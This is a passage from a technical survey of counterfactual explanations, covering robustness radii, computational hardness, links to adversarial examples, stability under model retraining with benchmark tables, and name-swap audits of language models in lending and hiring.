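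√(d × (m/d)²) = m/√d.

For m = 2, this gives:

| Number of features | Change needed in one feature alone | Euclidean length of the joint change | Change needed in each feature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |

The ICE curves in every row have a slope of 1 and a crossing 2 units away. An auditor who saw only the curves for the 100-feature model would overestimate its Euclidean radius by a factor of ten.

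These tiny changes change the decision only if they all push the score the same way. If 100 features each had an independent error of 0.02, as likely to be positive as negative, most of the errors would cancel. The score would typically move by about 0.2, a tenth of the amount needed to change the decision. The small radius therefore matters more when someone chooses the changes deliberately than when they are random.

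Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, give the general formula. For a linear score with weights w and a gap of m between the current score and the target, the smallest Euclidean change is

(m/‖w‖²) · w,

where ‖w‖ is the Euclidean length of the list of weights. In the loan example, m is 6 and the weights are 2 and −3. Income therefore rises by 6/13 × 2 = 0.92 units and missed payments fall by 6/13 × 3 = 1.38, which gives the point above.

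ICE curves can completely miss a nearby change in a model's decision when that change depends on an interaction between features. Suppose a bank's fraud filter blocks a transfer only if it is large and the recipient is new. For a small transfer to a known recipient, the ICE curves for amount and recipient are both flat, because each varies one feature while the other stays fixed, but the filter blocks the transfer if both change. Varying two features at once would reveal this, but with 100 features there are 4,950 pairs to check, and 161,700 groups of three. A counterfactual search can change several features in one step, although a flat output doesn't indicate which ones to try.

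### Upper bounds and guarantees

A valid counterfactual at distance D proves only that the radius is at most D, because the search may have missed a closer one. If a heuristic search returned only the counterfactual with 70,000 euros and three missed payments, the applicant's L1 radius would seem to be 3 when it is 2. More searching can only lower the estimate, and a search that finds no counterfactual gives no bound on the radius.

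A lower bound on the radius requires showing that the decision stays the same at every input within that distance. Queries alone can't show this for an arbitrary model with continuous features, because the decision might differ at some point between the inputs tested. Knowing more about how the model behaves can make a bound possible. For example, if the score never changes by more than L per unit of distance, a case whose score is m above the threshold has a radius of at least m/L.

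It also helps if the model is monotone, meaning that changing a feature in a given direction can only push the decision one way, as with income and missed payments in the loan formula. For an applicant with an income of 70,000 euros and one missed payment, an auditor who knows that the model is monotone can certify a whole range with one query, at 60,000 euros and two missed payments. The score there is 6, so the bank must also approve everyone who earns at least that much and has missed no more than two payments.

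Someone with access to the model's internals can translate the model into constraints for an exact solver. Many neural networks consist of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Each unit becomes a pair of linear cases, with a yes-or-no variable for which case applies. The solver then checks whether any input within distance r of the original gets a different decision. It either finds such an input, which shows that the radius is at most r, or proves that none exists, which shows that the radius is larger than r. Repeating this with different values of r narrows down the radius. This is a form of formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check a system's behaviour.

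### How hard exact search is

*On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) collects what researchers have proved about different types of models. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it could also be used to solve, in polynomial time, every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most researchers believe that no such algorithm exists, but nobody has proved it.

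| Type of model | Finding a nearest counterfactual |
| --- | --- |
| Linear classifier | Polynomial time |
| Decision tree | Polynomial time |
| Monotone model | Polynomial time |
| Nearest-neighbour classifier | Polynomial time with the Euclidean distance; NP-hard with the L1 distance or binary features |
| ReLU neural network | NP-hard |
| Ensemble of linear classifiers | NP-hard |
| Ensemble of decision trees | NP-hard |

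For a single decision tree, it is easy to find the nearest input that gets the wanted decision, because each of the tree's end points covers a simple box of inputs. A program can compute the distance to every box with that decision and keep the smallest. In an ensemble, the decision depends on which end point the case reaches in every tree. Fifty trees with eight end points each have up to 8⁵⁰ combinations, or about 10⁴⁵, although many of them are impossible. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) report the same difference for finding the smallest set of features whose change can switch the decision, which takes polynomial time for decision trees and is NP-hard for neural networks and tree ensembles.

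Finding a nearly optimal counterfactual is also hard. Artelt and colleagues cite an earlier proof that, for ReLU networks with n neurons and the L1 distance, any polynomial-time algorithm will sometimes return a counterfactual roughly ln n times as far away as the nearest one, unless P = NP. Their own theorems concern Wachter and colleagues' objective, which combines the gap to the wanted output with the distance from the original input. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, tree ensembles and nearest-neighbour models with binary features, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a result within even an exponentially large factor of the optimum, again unless P = NP.

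These results describe the worst case, and almost all of them assume binary or categorical features. The question is largely open for continuous features such as income. Artelt and colleagues accept that heuristic counterfactuals are often useful and suggest giving up on the best one in many applications. That is reasonable for an applicant who wants an explanation, since they can learn something true from any valid counterfactual, but less satisfactory for a robustness test, where the aim is to find the shortest distance.

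### Fewer queries for monotone models

*A query-optimal algorithm for finding counterfactuals* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2022) shows how much monotonicity can help someone who can only query the model. The algorithm works for monotone models with two possible decisions and measures distance by the number of features changed. With high probability, it finds every set of features that forms an optimal counterfactual.

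The obvious way to find the nearest counterfactual is to try changing every single feature, then every pair, then every group of three. With 1,000 features, this can take about 167 million queries if the nearest counterfactual changes three. Blanc and colleagues instead treat the model as a decision tree and work out only the parts they need. A case follows one path through the tree, and changing a single feature can alter the decision only if the path tests that feature. If two changes are needed, the second feature must be on the path that the case follows after the first change. When no path tests more than 10 features, three changes leave roughly 10³ = 1,000 routes to explore, although finding out which feature the tree tests next also takes queries.

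The total number of queries is about

S^O(Δ) × log d,

where Δ is the number of features that the nearest counterfactual changes and O(Δ) stands for at most a constant multiple of Δ. S is what they call the sensitivity of the model. For a single case, it is the number of features that could switch the decision on their own, or in other words the number of ICE curves that cross the decision boundary if drawn over the full range of values. S is the highest such number for any possible input. For the small transfer to a known recipient, the number is zero, although a counterfactual lies two changes away.

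Blanc and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better. Methods that change one feature at a time from the original case can do far worse. Even if only one feature matters and changing it is enough to change the prediction, they need a number of queries proportional to d. The same is true for an auditor who draws one ICE curve after another.

The table lists monotone models as easy, which is consistent with the lower bound because the two use different definitions of a nearest counterfactual. For a monotone model, one can start with every feature at its most favourable value, then restore the original values one at a time, keeping each restoration that preserves the new decision. This takes about d queries and leaves only necessary changes, but a different set of changes might be smaller.

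Blanc and colleagues' work is purely theoretical, and an auditor would have to establish that the model is monotone before applying it. ICE curves can disprove monotonicity but not prove it, so the auditor would have to rely on how the developer built the model.

### Guarantees for small models

Exact solvers can work on models of moderate size despite NP-hardness. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, use such solvers to find counterfactuals that hold for a whole region of inputs. Each explanation lists which features to change and which must stay fixed, and leaves the rest free to vary.

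Suppose the fraud filter also blocks every transfer to an account on a watch list. It allows a large transfer to a known recipient who isn't on the list. One explanation is that the filter would have blocked the transfer if the recipient had been new and the amount had stayed large, whether or not the account was on the list. The program finds such explanations in two stages:

1. It starts by letting every feature change. It then goes through the features and asks the solver whether the decision can still switch if this one keeps its original value. If so, the feature stays fixed from then on. The features left over are all necessary, and the solver supplies new values for them.
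2. It goes through the fixed features and asks whether the new decision is certain whatever value this one takes. If so, the feature becomes free.

The first stage also yields a limited robustness guarantee. No change confined to only some of the listed features can switch the decision, however large it is. The list need not be the shortest possible. For a small transfer to a known recipient who isn't on the watch list, the program might return the amount and the recipient, since changing either alone wouldn't switch the decision, even though changing the watch-list status alone would. The first stage also doesn't minimise distance, so it gives no numerical radius.

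Running the second stage on the original case gives a stronger guarantee. It finds a set of features that fixes the decision whatever values the other features take. For tree ensembles, these sets contained an average of 9 features, in datasets with an average of 27.

Ignatiev and colleagues tested their method on 3,755 predictions from 21 tabular datasets. The tree ensembles had 50 trees per class, and the neural networks had between 273 and 1,121 parameters, about the size of the network that Wachter and colleagues trained on law student data. Every search finished, taking an average of 2.1 seconds for the tree ensembles and 0.3 seconds for the networks. The explanations left 58% of the features free to vary for tree ensembles but only 17% for neural networks. For about a fifth of the network predictions, the region shrank to a single point.

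They also tried to list all the nearest counterfactuals for the tree ensembles, measuring distance by the number of features changed. The search exceeded the five-minute limit in 428 of the 3,755 cases. The other cases had between 1 and 17,697 nearest counterfactuals, with a median of 19.

Even with its regional guarantee, the new method changed no more features than DiCE in 87% of cases for tree ensembles and 80% for neural networks. The method of Wachter and colleagues changed about 20 features on average, but it minimises a different distance, so this count is not a fair measure of its quality.

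### Counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples

Security researchers were searching for adversarial examples, such as slightly altered images that fool a classifier, before counterfactual explanations became popular. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, points out that both searches can minimise the same combination of the distance from the original input and the gap between the model's output and the wanted output. Wachter and colleagues called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name", though they thought the two used different distance measures and that adversarial examples often described impossible inputs. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, consider the two formally equivalent and say they differ in what the features mean. For example, a person can make sense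 of a change in income, but not of a slight change in each of 784 pixels.

Freiesleben objects that a perfect image classifier would still have counterfactuals but no adversarial examples, because it would never misclassify an image. For a picture of a 3, the nearest counterfactual might be a similar picture that really shows a 9. He concludes that an adversarial example must be misclassified, while a counterfactual may be classified correctly or not. In his doctoral thesis, *What Does Explainable AI Explain?* (Freiesleben, 2022), he describes adversarial examples as counterfactual explanations that change the prediction but not the fact being predicted.

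In his loan example, a woman learns that she would have got the loan with a salary 5,000 euros higher and one fewer outstanding loan. If people in that position repay more reliably, the model is right to treat them differently. But if she could also get the loan by adding two pets to the application form, the approval would be a mistake she could exploit, because her ability to repay would be the same.

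A small radius shows a fault only if the correct answer stays the same over that distance. Any lender with a cut-off will have applicants just above and just below it, and their small radius is not a sign of a defect. Neither an ICE curve nor a counterfactual search can show whether the correct answer changes, because both use only the model's output. For invented applicants, there may be no correct answer to compare with, since nobody will ever observe whether they repay.

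Freiesleben's second distinction is that a counterfactual has to be the nearest input with a different decision, while an attacker needs only one that is close enough. Suppose a heuristic search for a loan counterfactual returns a point that is slightly too far away and also changes the applicant's gender. The applicant might conclude that gender mattered even though the model ignores it. The same point would still work as an attack. Heuristic search is therefore better suited to proving that a model is fragile than to explaining its decisions.

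Pawelczyk and colleagues proved that, for a linear score and with suitable settings, the counterfactual method of Wachter and colleagues finds the same point as two attacks, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack. They then ran these methods on income, bail and credit data, using logistic regression and neural networks. They also included another counterfactual method and another attack, both of which use a generative model to keep the changed inputs realistic.

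For each case, they ranked the features by how much each method changed them and measured how well the rankings agreed, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Agreement was highest between methods of the same kind, at 0.90 to 1.00. For a neural network trained on the income data, the two generative methods agreed at 0.98, but the generative counterfactual method agreed with the other two attacks at only 0.63 and 0.70. Agreement therefore depended more on whether the methods were restricted to realistic inputs than on whether they were designed for explanation or attack.

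To make the comparison fair, Pawelczyk and colleagues used the Euclidean distance throughout and let every feature change. This removed two of the main ways counterfactual explanations differ in practice: preferring to change few features and excluding features that people can't change. They also didn't check whether the decisions at the new points were correct. They found that the search procedures are nearly interchangeable, which is compatible with Freiesleben's distinction between what the procedures find.

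### Scoring a whole model

If the distance to the nearest counterfactual measures robustness at one case, its average over many cases can serve as a score for the model. *CERTIFAI* (Sharma, Henderson and Ghosh, 2019) proposes such a score, the average distance to the counterfactuals its search finds, which needs only query access to the model. Like MOC, it uses an evolutionary search, but it allows only candidates that already get a different decision and keeps those closest to the original.

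*A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025) criticises CERTIFAI for considering only distance and ignoring qualities such as sparsity. Ignoring sparsity is a weakness in an explanation but an advantage in a robustness test, because a search that required few changed features would miss cases where small changes to many features switch the model's prediction.

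Sharma and colleagues tested three image classifiers on 5,000 images. They measured distance as 1 divided by an index of visual similarity, so two identical images have a distance of 1 rather than 0. For comparison, they computed CLEVER, an earlier robustness score that requires access to the model's gradients.

| Image classifier | CERTIFAI score (95% confidence interval) | CLEVER score |
| --- | --- | --- |
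| Inception-v3 | 1.17 (1.09–1.25) | 0.229 |
| MobileNet | 1.08 (1.06–1.09) | 0.151 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.06 (1.05–1.08) | 0.137 |

Both scores rank the classifiers in the same order, which suggests that queries can partly replace access to gradients. However, the comparison covers only three models, and the intervals for MobileNet and ResNet-50 overlap.

For tabular data, they divided the average distance by the typical distance between two cases of the same class to make scores comparable across datasets. Test accuracy is in brackets.

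| Dataset | Decision tree | Support vector machine | Neural network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diabetes | 0.074 (73.3%) | 0.387 (81.4%) | 0.486 (98.6%) |
| Breast cancer | 0.081 (95.8%) | 0.121 (96.5%) | 0.124 (96.5%) |
| Iris flowers | 0.132 (95.7%) | 0.235 (95.7%) | 0.241 (95.7%) |

The neural network scored highest for robustness on all three datasets, although its lead over the support vector machine, another flexible classifier, was tiny on two of them. On the iris data, all three models were equally accurate, but the decision tree's boundaries were closer to the data points. Accuracy on test data therefore doesn't show how small a change in the input would change a model's prediction.

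All these distances come from a heuristic search, so each is an upper bound on the true radius. A model can get a high score because it is robust or because the search missed closer counterfactuals. The decision trees would have allowed a check, since their exact radius is easy to compute, but Sharma and colleagues don't report one. The search can also take a lot of computation. For small images of handwritten digits, they used 30,000 candidates over 1,000 rounds, which could require up to 30 million queries per image.

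An average can also hide fragile cases. A model with a radius of 0.5 for every case gets the same score as one with a radius of 0.01 for half of the cases and 0.99 for the other half. A high score isn't always desirable, either. A lending model that approved almost everyone regardless of income or missed payments would have a very large average radius, because hardly any change to the inputs would affect its decisions.

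## Whether a counterfactual explanation stays valid when the model changes

A counterfactual explanation describes one fixed model, but a lender may retrain or replace its model before an applicant has time to act. The applicant with an income of 40,000 euros and two missed payments learns that 55,000 euros would have been enough. If the bank later raises its threshold from 5 to 5.5, the required income becomes 57,500 euros, and the bank will refuse this applicant again at 55,000. Retraining can have the same effect even if the threshold stays at 5. If the weight on income falls from 2 to 1.9, the score at 55,000 euros is 1.9 × 5.5 − 6 = 4.45, and approval requires an income of about 57,900 euros.

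The nearest counterfactual lies on the decision boundary or just past it, so a slight shift of the boundary can make it invalid. Vidal and Ferry (2026) note in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that this makes optimal counterfactuals particularly unstable when randomness in training produces different models. If the boundary is as likely to move one way as the other, a counterfactual exactly on it has about an even chance of remaining valid.

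### Defining robustness to model change

Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, define the robustness of a counterfactual x′ as the probability that it stays valid for a model f drawn at random from a stated collection Q of later models:

R(x′) = Pr[f(x′) = wanted decision], with f drawn from Q.

Suppose the bank's next threshold is equally likely to be 4.5, 5, 5.5 or 6, and nothing else changes. For the applicant with two missed payments, an income of 55,000 euros has a robustness of 50%, 57,500 euros has 75%, and 60,000 euros has 100%. If a threshold of 7 were also possible, 60,000 euros might not be enough.

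*Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning*, a survey by Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2024), distinguishes model change from two other ways counterfactuals can fail. Equally accurate models may disagree, and people may carry out the advice imprecisely, as when an applicant reaches only 54,900 euros. *A Generalized-Bayes Perspective on Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) measures robustness to such shortfalls by adding small random errors to the counterfactual.

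### How robust methods choose a counterfactual

One approach is to plan for the worst model within a set limit. ROAR, a method from 2021, alternates between two steps: it finds the permitted change in the model's weights that harms the current candidate most, then adjusts the candidate to work under that change. Suppose each weight in the loan formula may move by up to 0.1. The least favourable weights are 1.9 for income and 3.1 for missed payments, so the applicant with two missed payments needs

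1.9 × income − 6.2 ≥ 5,

or about 59,000 euros. ROAR works directly only for linear models. For others, it relies on LIME's local linear approximation, which may be wrong.

A limit of 0.1 on every weight is arbitrary. Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, instead consider all models that fit the training data almost as well as the best one, known as the Rashomon set. They approximate this set by an ellipsoid around the best weights θ, which gives a formula for the lowest score that any model in it assigns to x′:

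θ·x′ − √(2ε · x′ᵀH⁻¹x′).

Here ε is the permitted loss of fit, and H describes how quickly the fit worsens as the weights change. The second term is large when the score depends on weights that the data barely determine. For neural networks, the method varies only the last layer's weights.

Jabbari (2026), in *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity*, allows the competing models to be of different types, such as a decision tree and a neural network, and looks for one change that all of them accept. Such a change may not exist. Of the two models with identical attributions discussed earlier, one rewards high incomes and the other low ones. For an applicant with two missed payments, the first approves incomes of at least 55,000 euros and the second incomes of at most 25,000, so no income satisfies both. With one missed payment, both approve an income of 40,000 euros. In Jabbari's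 experiments, requiring approval from more diverse models could greatly reduce the success rate.

Interval certificates prove that a counterfactual stays valid for every model within such limits. They replace each weight with a range and calculate the possible scores. With the same limits of 0.1, an income of 60,000 euros and two missed payments gives a score between 5.2 and 6.8, so every permitted model approves. RNCE, from *Interval Abstractions for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2024), applies this idea to neural networks.

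A related method, APΔS, tests random weight changes within the limits instead of covering them all. In Kostrzewa and Zięba's settings, each test uses 1,378 random changes. If only 99.5% of the possible changes left the counterfactual valid, the chance of 1,378 successes in a row would be 0.995¹³⁷⁸, or about 0.001. If all 1,378 succeed, we can therefore say with 99.9% confidence that at least 99.5% of changes leave the counterfactual valid, but a rare change could still make it invalid.

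Local stability tests use only the current model, so they measure robustness to retraining only indirectly. RobX makes many small random changes to a candidate counterfactual's features and queries the model at each point. It then subtracts the standard deviation of the approval probabilities from their mean. If the probabilities average 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the stability score is 0.75. When the score is too low, RobX moves the candidate towards a nearby approved training case that passes the test. RobX checks the surrounding points because, as Jiang and colleagues explain, a high approval probability at the counterfactual alone may not be enough for complex models.

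Retraining the model many times gives more direct evidence. In BetaRCE, the method from *Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on their Robustness to Model Change* (2024), the user defines which retrained models are possible. The method then trains a sample of them and searches for a counterfactual that enough of them accept. Its standard setting uses 32 models. If all 32 accept the counterfactual, the probability that another such model would accept it is at least 91%, with 95% confidence, assuming every value of that probability was equally credible beforehand. A stronger claim would need more models. An outsider who can only query the bank's model can't use this method, because it requires the training data and procedure.

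### The September 2026 benchmark

Each method's inventors chose the changed models they tested it against, often only one per dataset. Kostrzewa and Zięba instead generated counterfactuals with six robust methods and two baselines, then tested them all against the same changed models. On each of four datasets, covering breast tumours, diabetes, wine quality and home-equity credit (HELOC), they trained five neural networks that differed only in their random starting weights. They then made 25 changed versions of every network for each of eight kinds of change, or 4,000 in total, and did not use these to search for counterfactuals or to tune the search.

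| Kind of change | What differs from the original | Share of test predictions changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bootstrap retraining | Random resample of the training cases | 4.92% |
| Architecture | Number and width of layers | 4.69% |
| New initialisation | Random starting weights | 4.57% |
| Label update | 1%, 5% or 10% of training labels | 3.69% |
| Training configuration | Optimiser, learning rate or weight decay | 3.10% |
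| Data addition | New cases from a reserved pool | 2.18% |
| Data deletion | 1%, 5% or 10% fewer training cases | 1.87% |
| Bounded perturbation | Small random shifts in the weights | 0.95% |

The small weight changes that several robust methods plan for therefore alter the fewest predictions. Bootstrap retraining alters about five times as many.

The next table gives the average robustness over all eight kinds of change, with the distance from the original case in brackets. The distance is the change in each feature divided by that feature's median absolute deviation, averaged over the features. RBR, the only robust method not described above, is designed for the worst shift in the data near the boundary. The baselines are the method of Wachter and colleagues and a search for the nearest suitable real case.

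| Method | Breast tumours | Diabetes | Wine | HELOC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wachter and colleagues | 67.8% (1.16) | 58.6% (0.45) | 60.2% (0.31) | 52.1% (0.44) |
| Nearest real case | 94.8% (1.55) | 85.9% (1.20) | 82.0% (0.72) | 83.1% (0.86) |
| ROAR with LIME | 94.9% (1.23) | 93.2% (1.31) | 93.1% (0.41) | 92.7% (0.48) |
| RBR | 77.1% (1.10) | 81.7% (0.54) | 76.5% (0.33) | 66.8% (0.49) |
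| APΔS | 58.5% (0.69) | 83.5% (0.28) | 95.7% (0.24) | 94.7% (0.36) |
| RNCE | 98.5% (1.57) | 97.9% (1.34) | 98.9% (0.86) | 99.2% (0.95) |
| BetaRCE | 97.0% (1.86) | 99.3% (1.13) | 97.1% (0.53) | 97.8% (0.92) |
| RobX, balanced | 99.9% (1.92) | 100.0% (1.36) | 99.9% (0.80) | 100.0% (0.96) |
| RobX, strict | 100.0% (2.62) | 100.0% (2.32) | 100.0% (1.30) | 100.0% (1.37) |

Robustness differed greatly between kinds of change, which the averages don't show. On the breast-tumour data, APΔS had a robustness of 94% under bounded perturbations but only 11% when the network started from new random weights, and 16% when its architecture changed. RobX was the most consistent, with a robustness of at least 99.4% for every dataset and kind of change. RNCE stayed at 95% or more and BetaRCE above 91%.

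Stability usually requires a larger change from the applicant. On the HELOC data, the balanced version of RobX moved cases more than twice as far as the method of Wachter and colleagues. The strict version moved them over 40% further than the balanced version, for no measurable gain. But distance alone doesn't guarantee stability. The nearest real case on HELOC was almost as far away as BetaRCE's counterfactuals, yet it remained valid for only 83% of the changed models, compared with 98% for BetaRCE's.

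The robustness figures include only counterfactuals that were valid for the original model. On the wine data, 27% of ROAR's results were not, so on average only 68% of requests produced a counterfactual that was valid both before and after the model changed. APΔS ran out of time on about 10% of the breast-tumour cases and returned nothing.

The benchmark covers only neural networks with numeric features and two possible decisions. All the changed models were also trained on the same original datasets. The results therefore don't show whether these counterfactuals would stay valid if, for example, a recession changed which borrowers repay.

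### What the certificates cover

RNCE's certificates in the benchmark cover all changes in which no weight moves by more than 0.005. Its counterfactuals also remained valid after most retraining, but Kostrzewa and Zięba stress that this result depends on how they retrained the networks. A different retraining procedure could invalidate many of the same counterfactuals without contradicting the certificates.

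The certificates from APΔS are similarly narrow. Kostrzewa and Zięba set its limits by briefly updating each network on new data and measuring how far the weights moved. On the breast-tumour data, the limit was about 0.0075, and APΔS certified 86% of requested counterfactuals, even though few remained valid after retraining from a new initialisation.

Widening the limits doesn't solve the problem. Measuring the distance between independently trained networks instead raised the limit to between 0.62 and 0.71, and APΔS then found no counterfactual for any of the few cases tried. Two networks can make similar predictions with very different weights. For example, swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes many weights but no outputs. A limit wide enough to include ordinary retraining therefore also includes many networks that make poor predictions.

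### Probabilistic and Bayesian methods from 2026

In *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, Kostrzewa, Zieba and Stefanowski (2026) propose CROCE, a method that also uses retrained models, but only before it explains any decisions. They train 40 models on resampled data and average the models' approval probabilities for every training case. They then train a generative model to learn what cases look like at each level of this average. To explain a decision, CROCE searches for a nearby, plausible case whose average is at least γ, a threshold the user chooses.

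Raising γ from 0.7 to 0.9 for neural networks on HELOC increased robustness from 93% to 98%, but it also increased the total change in the features by almost half. The paper calls γ the minimum share of models that agree, whereas the program computes the models' average probability of approval. That average is 0.7 if 28 models give a probability of 1 and 12 give 0, and also if all 40 give 0.7 and therefore all predict approval.

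In the same test, BetaRCE's counterfactuals remained valid for only 79% of the changed models, compared with 98% on HELOC in the September benchmark. The figure is probably lower mainly because each changed model was trained only on data that had not been used to train the original model. BetaRCE reached 93% when the models were retrained on the original data plus new cases.

Duell and Fan (2026), in *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations Under Model Changes*, use a Bayesian model, which has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each. Their method, PSCE, looks for inputs where the average probability of the wanted decision is high and varies little across this distribution. They prove that after an update

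new probability ≥ old probability − 2√(D/2),

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the distribution over the weights has moved. If the old probability is 0.95, the new one is certain to stay at 0.5 or above as long as D is at most about 0.101. The bound is looser than necessary, because a standard inequality gives the same result without the factor of 2.

Duell and Fan tested the bound on breast-tumour data by adding 1% of the data at a time and adjusting only the network's last layer, in very small steps. D stayed below 0.0005 and the probability remained above 0.99. They acknowledge that the bound is only meaningful for small updates like these. The bank can't calculate D until it has updated the model, so it can't promise an applicant a particular bound in advance unless it commits to limiting the update.

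CROCE suits ordinary retraining and works with any type of classifier, but only experiments support its robustness. PSCE has a mathematical guarantee that covers only small updates to Bayesian models. Duell and Fan compared PSCE with two other Bayesian methods but not with CROCE, so it is unclear which of the two would do better on the same changes.

### Different explanations for similar people

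Even when the model stays the same, a small change in the applicant can also change the counterfactual a lot. Suppose the bank's explanations may change only one feature, missed payments are whole numbers, and a difference of 10,000 euros in income counts as the same distance as one missed payment. An applicant with an income of 40,000 euros and two missed payments is told that one fewer missed payment would have been enough for approval. For an applicant with 39,900 euros and the same record, removing one missed payment gives a score of 4.98, just short of approval, so the nearest counterfactual is an income 15,100 euros higher.

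Artelt, Vaquet and colleagues (*Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations*, 2021) call differences between counterfactuals unfair to individuals if one applicant has to do much more than another for no clear reason. They measure instability as the expected distance between the counterfactual for a case and the counterfactual for a slightly altered copy. For a linear classifier with d features, the expected squared Euclidean distance is d − 1 if each feature receives independent random noise with variance 1.

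This increase with d is less serious than it looks, because the noise moves the input itself by an expected squared distance of d. The nearest counterfactual lies straight across the boundary from the input, so it moves only when the input moves along the boundary. The counterfactual can jump further when the boundary is curved or, as in the loan example, when explanations are chosen to change few features. In their experiments, plausible counterfactuals were more stable than the closest ones.

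Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, measured how extreme the effect can be. They trained models on loan and violent-crime data so that the models appeared fair, but a slight change to the input led the search to a much easier counterfactual. For some groups, the suggested change became up to 20 times smaller. They built the models to behave this way, so this figure is not an estimate of the typical effect.

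### Tying each explanation to a model version

Applicants who follow counterfactual explanations can cause the model to change. Suppose many people raise their incomes to get a loan but don't repay more reliably. Their records enter the next round of training data, and the new model may give income less weight. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) therefore requires that the updated model still accept people whose changes were enough for the original one, however much of the new data the lender uses. Applicants may also compete for a limited number of loans. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025), one person follows the advice and is still rejected, because others have improved too and a stronger candidate has applied.

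A counterfactual explanation should therefore identify the model version it describes and the decision threshold used at the time. If the bank also gives a robustness figure, it should state which model changes that figure covers. The bank also has to keep the old version, because checking the explanation later means querying the model it describes. Whether the new model refuses or approves the applicant at 55,000 euros doesn't show whether the explanation was true when the bank issued it.

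## Changing the input of a language model

A language model takes text as input, so a row of a table has to be written as a prompt. Suppose the bank asks a language model whether to lend to someone who "earns 40,000 euros a year and has missed two payments". An auditor can replace 40,000 with 30,000, 50,000 and 60,000, keep every other word the same and record the answers, which gives an ICE curve for income. When only two values are of interest, such as a name common in one ethnic group and a name common in another, the curve has two points, and the two prompts form a matched pair.

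### Features, wording and chance

A table has a fixed list of columns, while anything in a prompt may affect the answer, including details that nobody would think of as a feature. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Google's Gemma-3-27B. A user asked the model to explain a program containing the function randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when the true range is 2 to 11. After the researchers' software renamed the parameters a and b, only 1 of 30 responses contained the mistake. The software found this cause by having a second language model read the responses, pick out unexpected behaviour and test 5 to 15 edits of the prompt. An auditor who varies only features listed beforehand would miss causes like this.

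Changing one fact in a text also tends to change others. Replacing "Mr." with "Mrs." indicates marital status as well as gender, and a name can suggest education, income or citizenship. Even a trivial change of wording can change the output. Karvonen and colleagues mention generated stories whose protagonist switched from Sarah to Anna after such edits. An auditor who swaps a name from one group for a name from another should therefore also swap names within a group, to see how much of the effect comes from changing the name at all.

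The last difficulty is that language models usually pick each word at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can get different answers. Each point on the curve is therefore a share of repeated answers, such as the share that approve a loan. If the model approves about half the time, the share in 30 answers has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30) = 0.09. The difference between two such shares has a standard error of 0.13, so a single pair of prompts with 30 answers each can reliably show only differences of about 25 percentage points or more. The 83-point difference from renaming the parameters is well above that.

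Comparing single answers is riskier. If the model approves with probability p for one prompt and q for the other, two answers disagree with probability

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p).

When p and q are both 0.5, the two outputs differ in half of the pairs even though the edit had no effect. Many researchers set the temperature, which controls how random the output is, to zero, so that the model always picks the most probable word. This removes most of the noise, but the output then stays the same when the probability of approval falls from 90% to 60%. An ICE curve loses the same kind of detail and turns into a step when a bank reveals only its decisions.

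### Hiring decisions with only the name changed

Economists have long tested employers by sending them fictitious applications that differ only in the applicant's name. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) applied this design to 14 language models. They took about 6,000 real American job postings and wrote four pairs of candidate profiles for each. The two profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. Each model, run at temperature zero, answered "yes" or "no" to whether each candidate should get a phone interview.

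GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, gave different answers for 1,396 of the 24,024 pairs. It chose only the White name in 953 of them and only the Black name in 443, so the gap was

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.1 percentage points.

Nine of the 13 later models significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and the other four, including GPT-5.4-mini from March 2026, showed no clear gap. Most of the later models also favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues see a reversal between model generations, although the older generation consists of a single model.

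A model's feature sensitivity is the share of pairs differing in only one feature that get different decisions. For GPT-3.5-turbo it was 5.8%. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest racial gap, 3.0 points in favour of Black names, but its answers differed in 3,643 pairs, or 15%. Most of these differences cancelled out, as rising and falling ICE curves do in a flat PDP. Some probably have nothing to do with race, since the model might also have changed its answer for another name from the same group.

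These gaps apply to one short prompt, and the same change of name can have a different effect in another. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found almost no effect of race or gender with simple hiring prompts that included an instruction not to discriminate. They then added a real company's name, location and culture. With details about Meta, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash all favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points. Asking the models to reason step by step removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps in interview rates reached 12 points.

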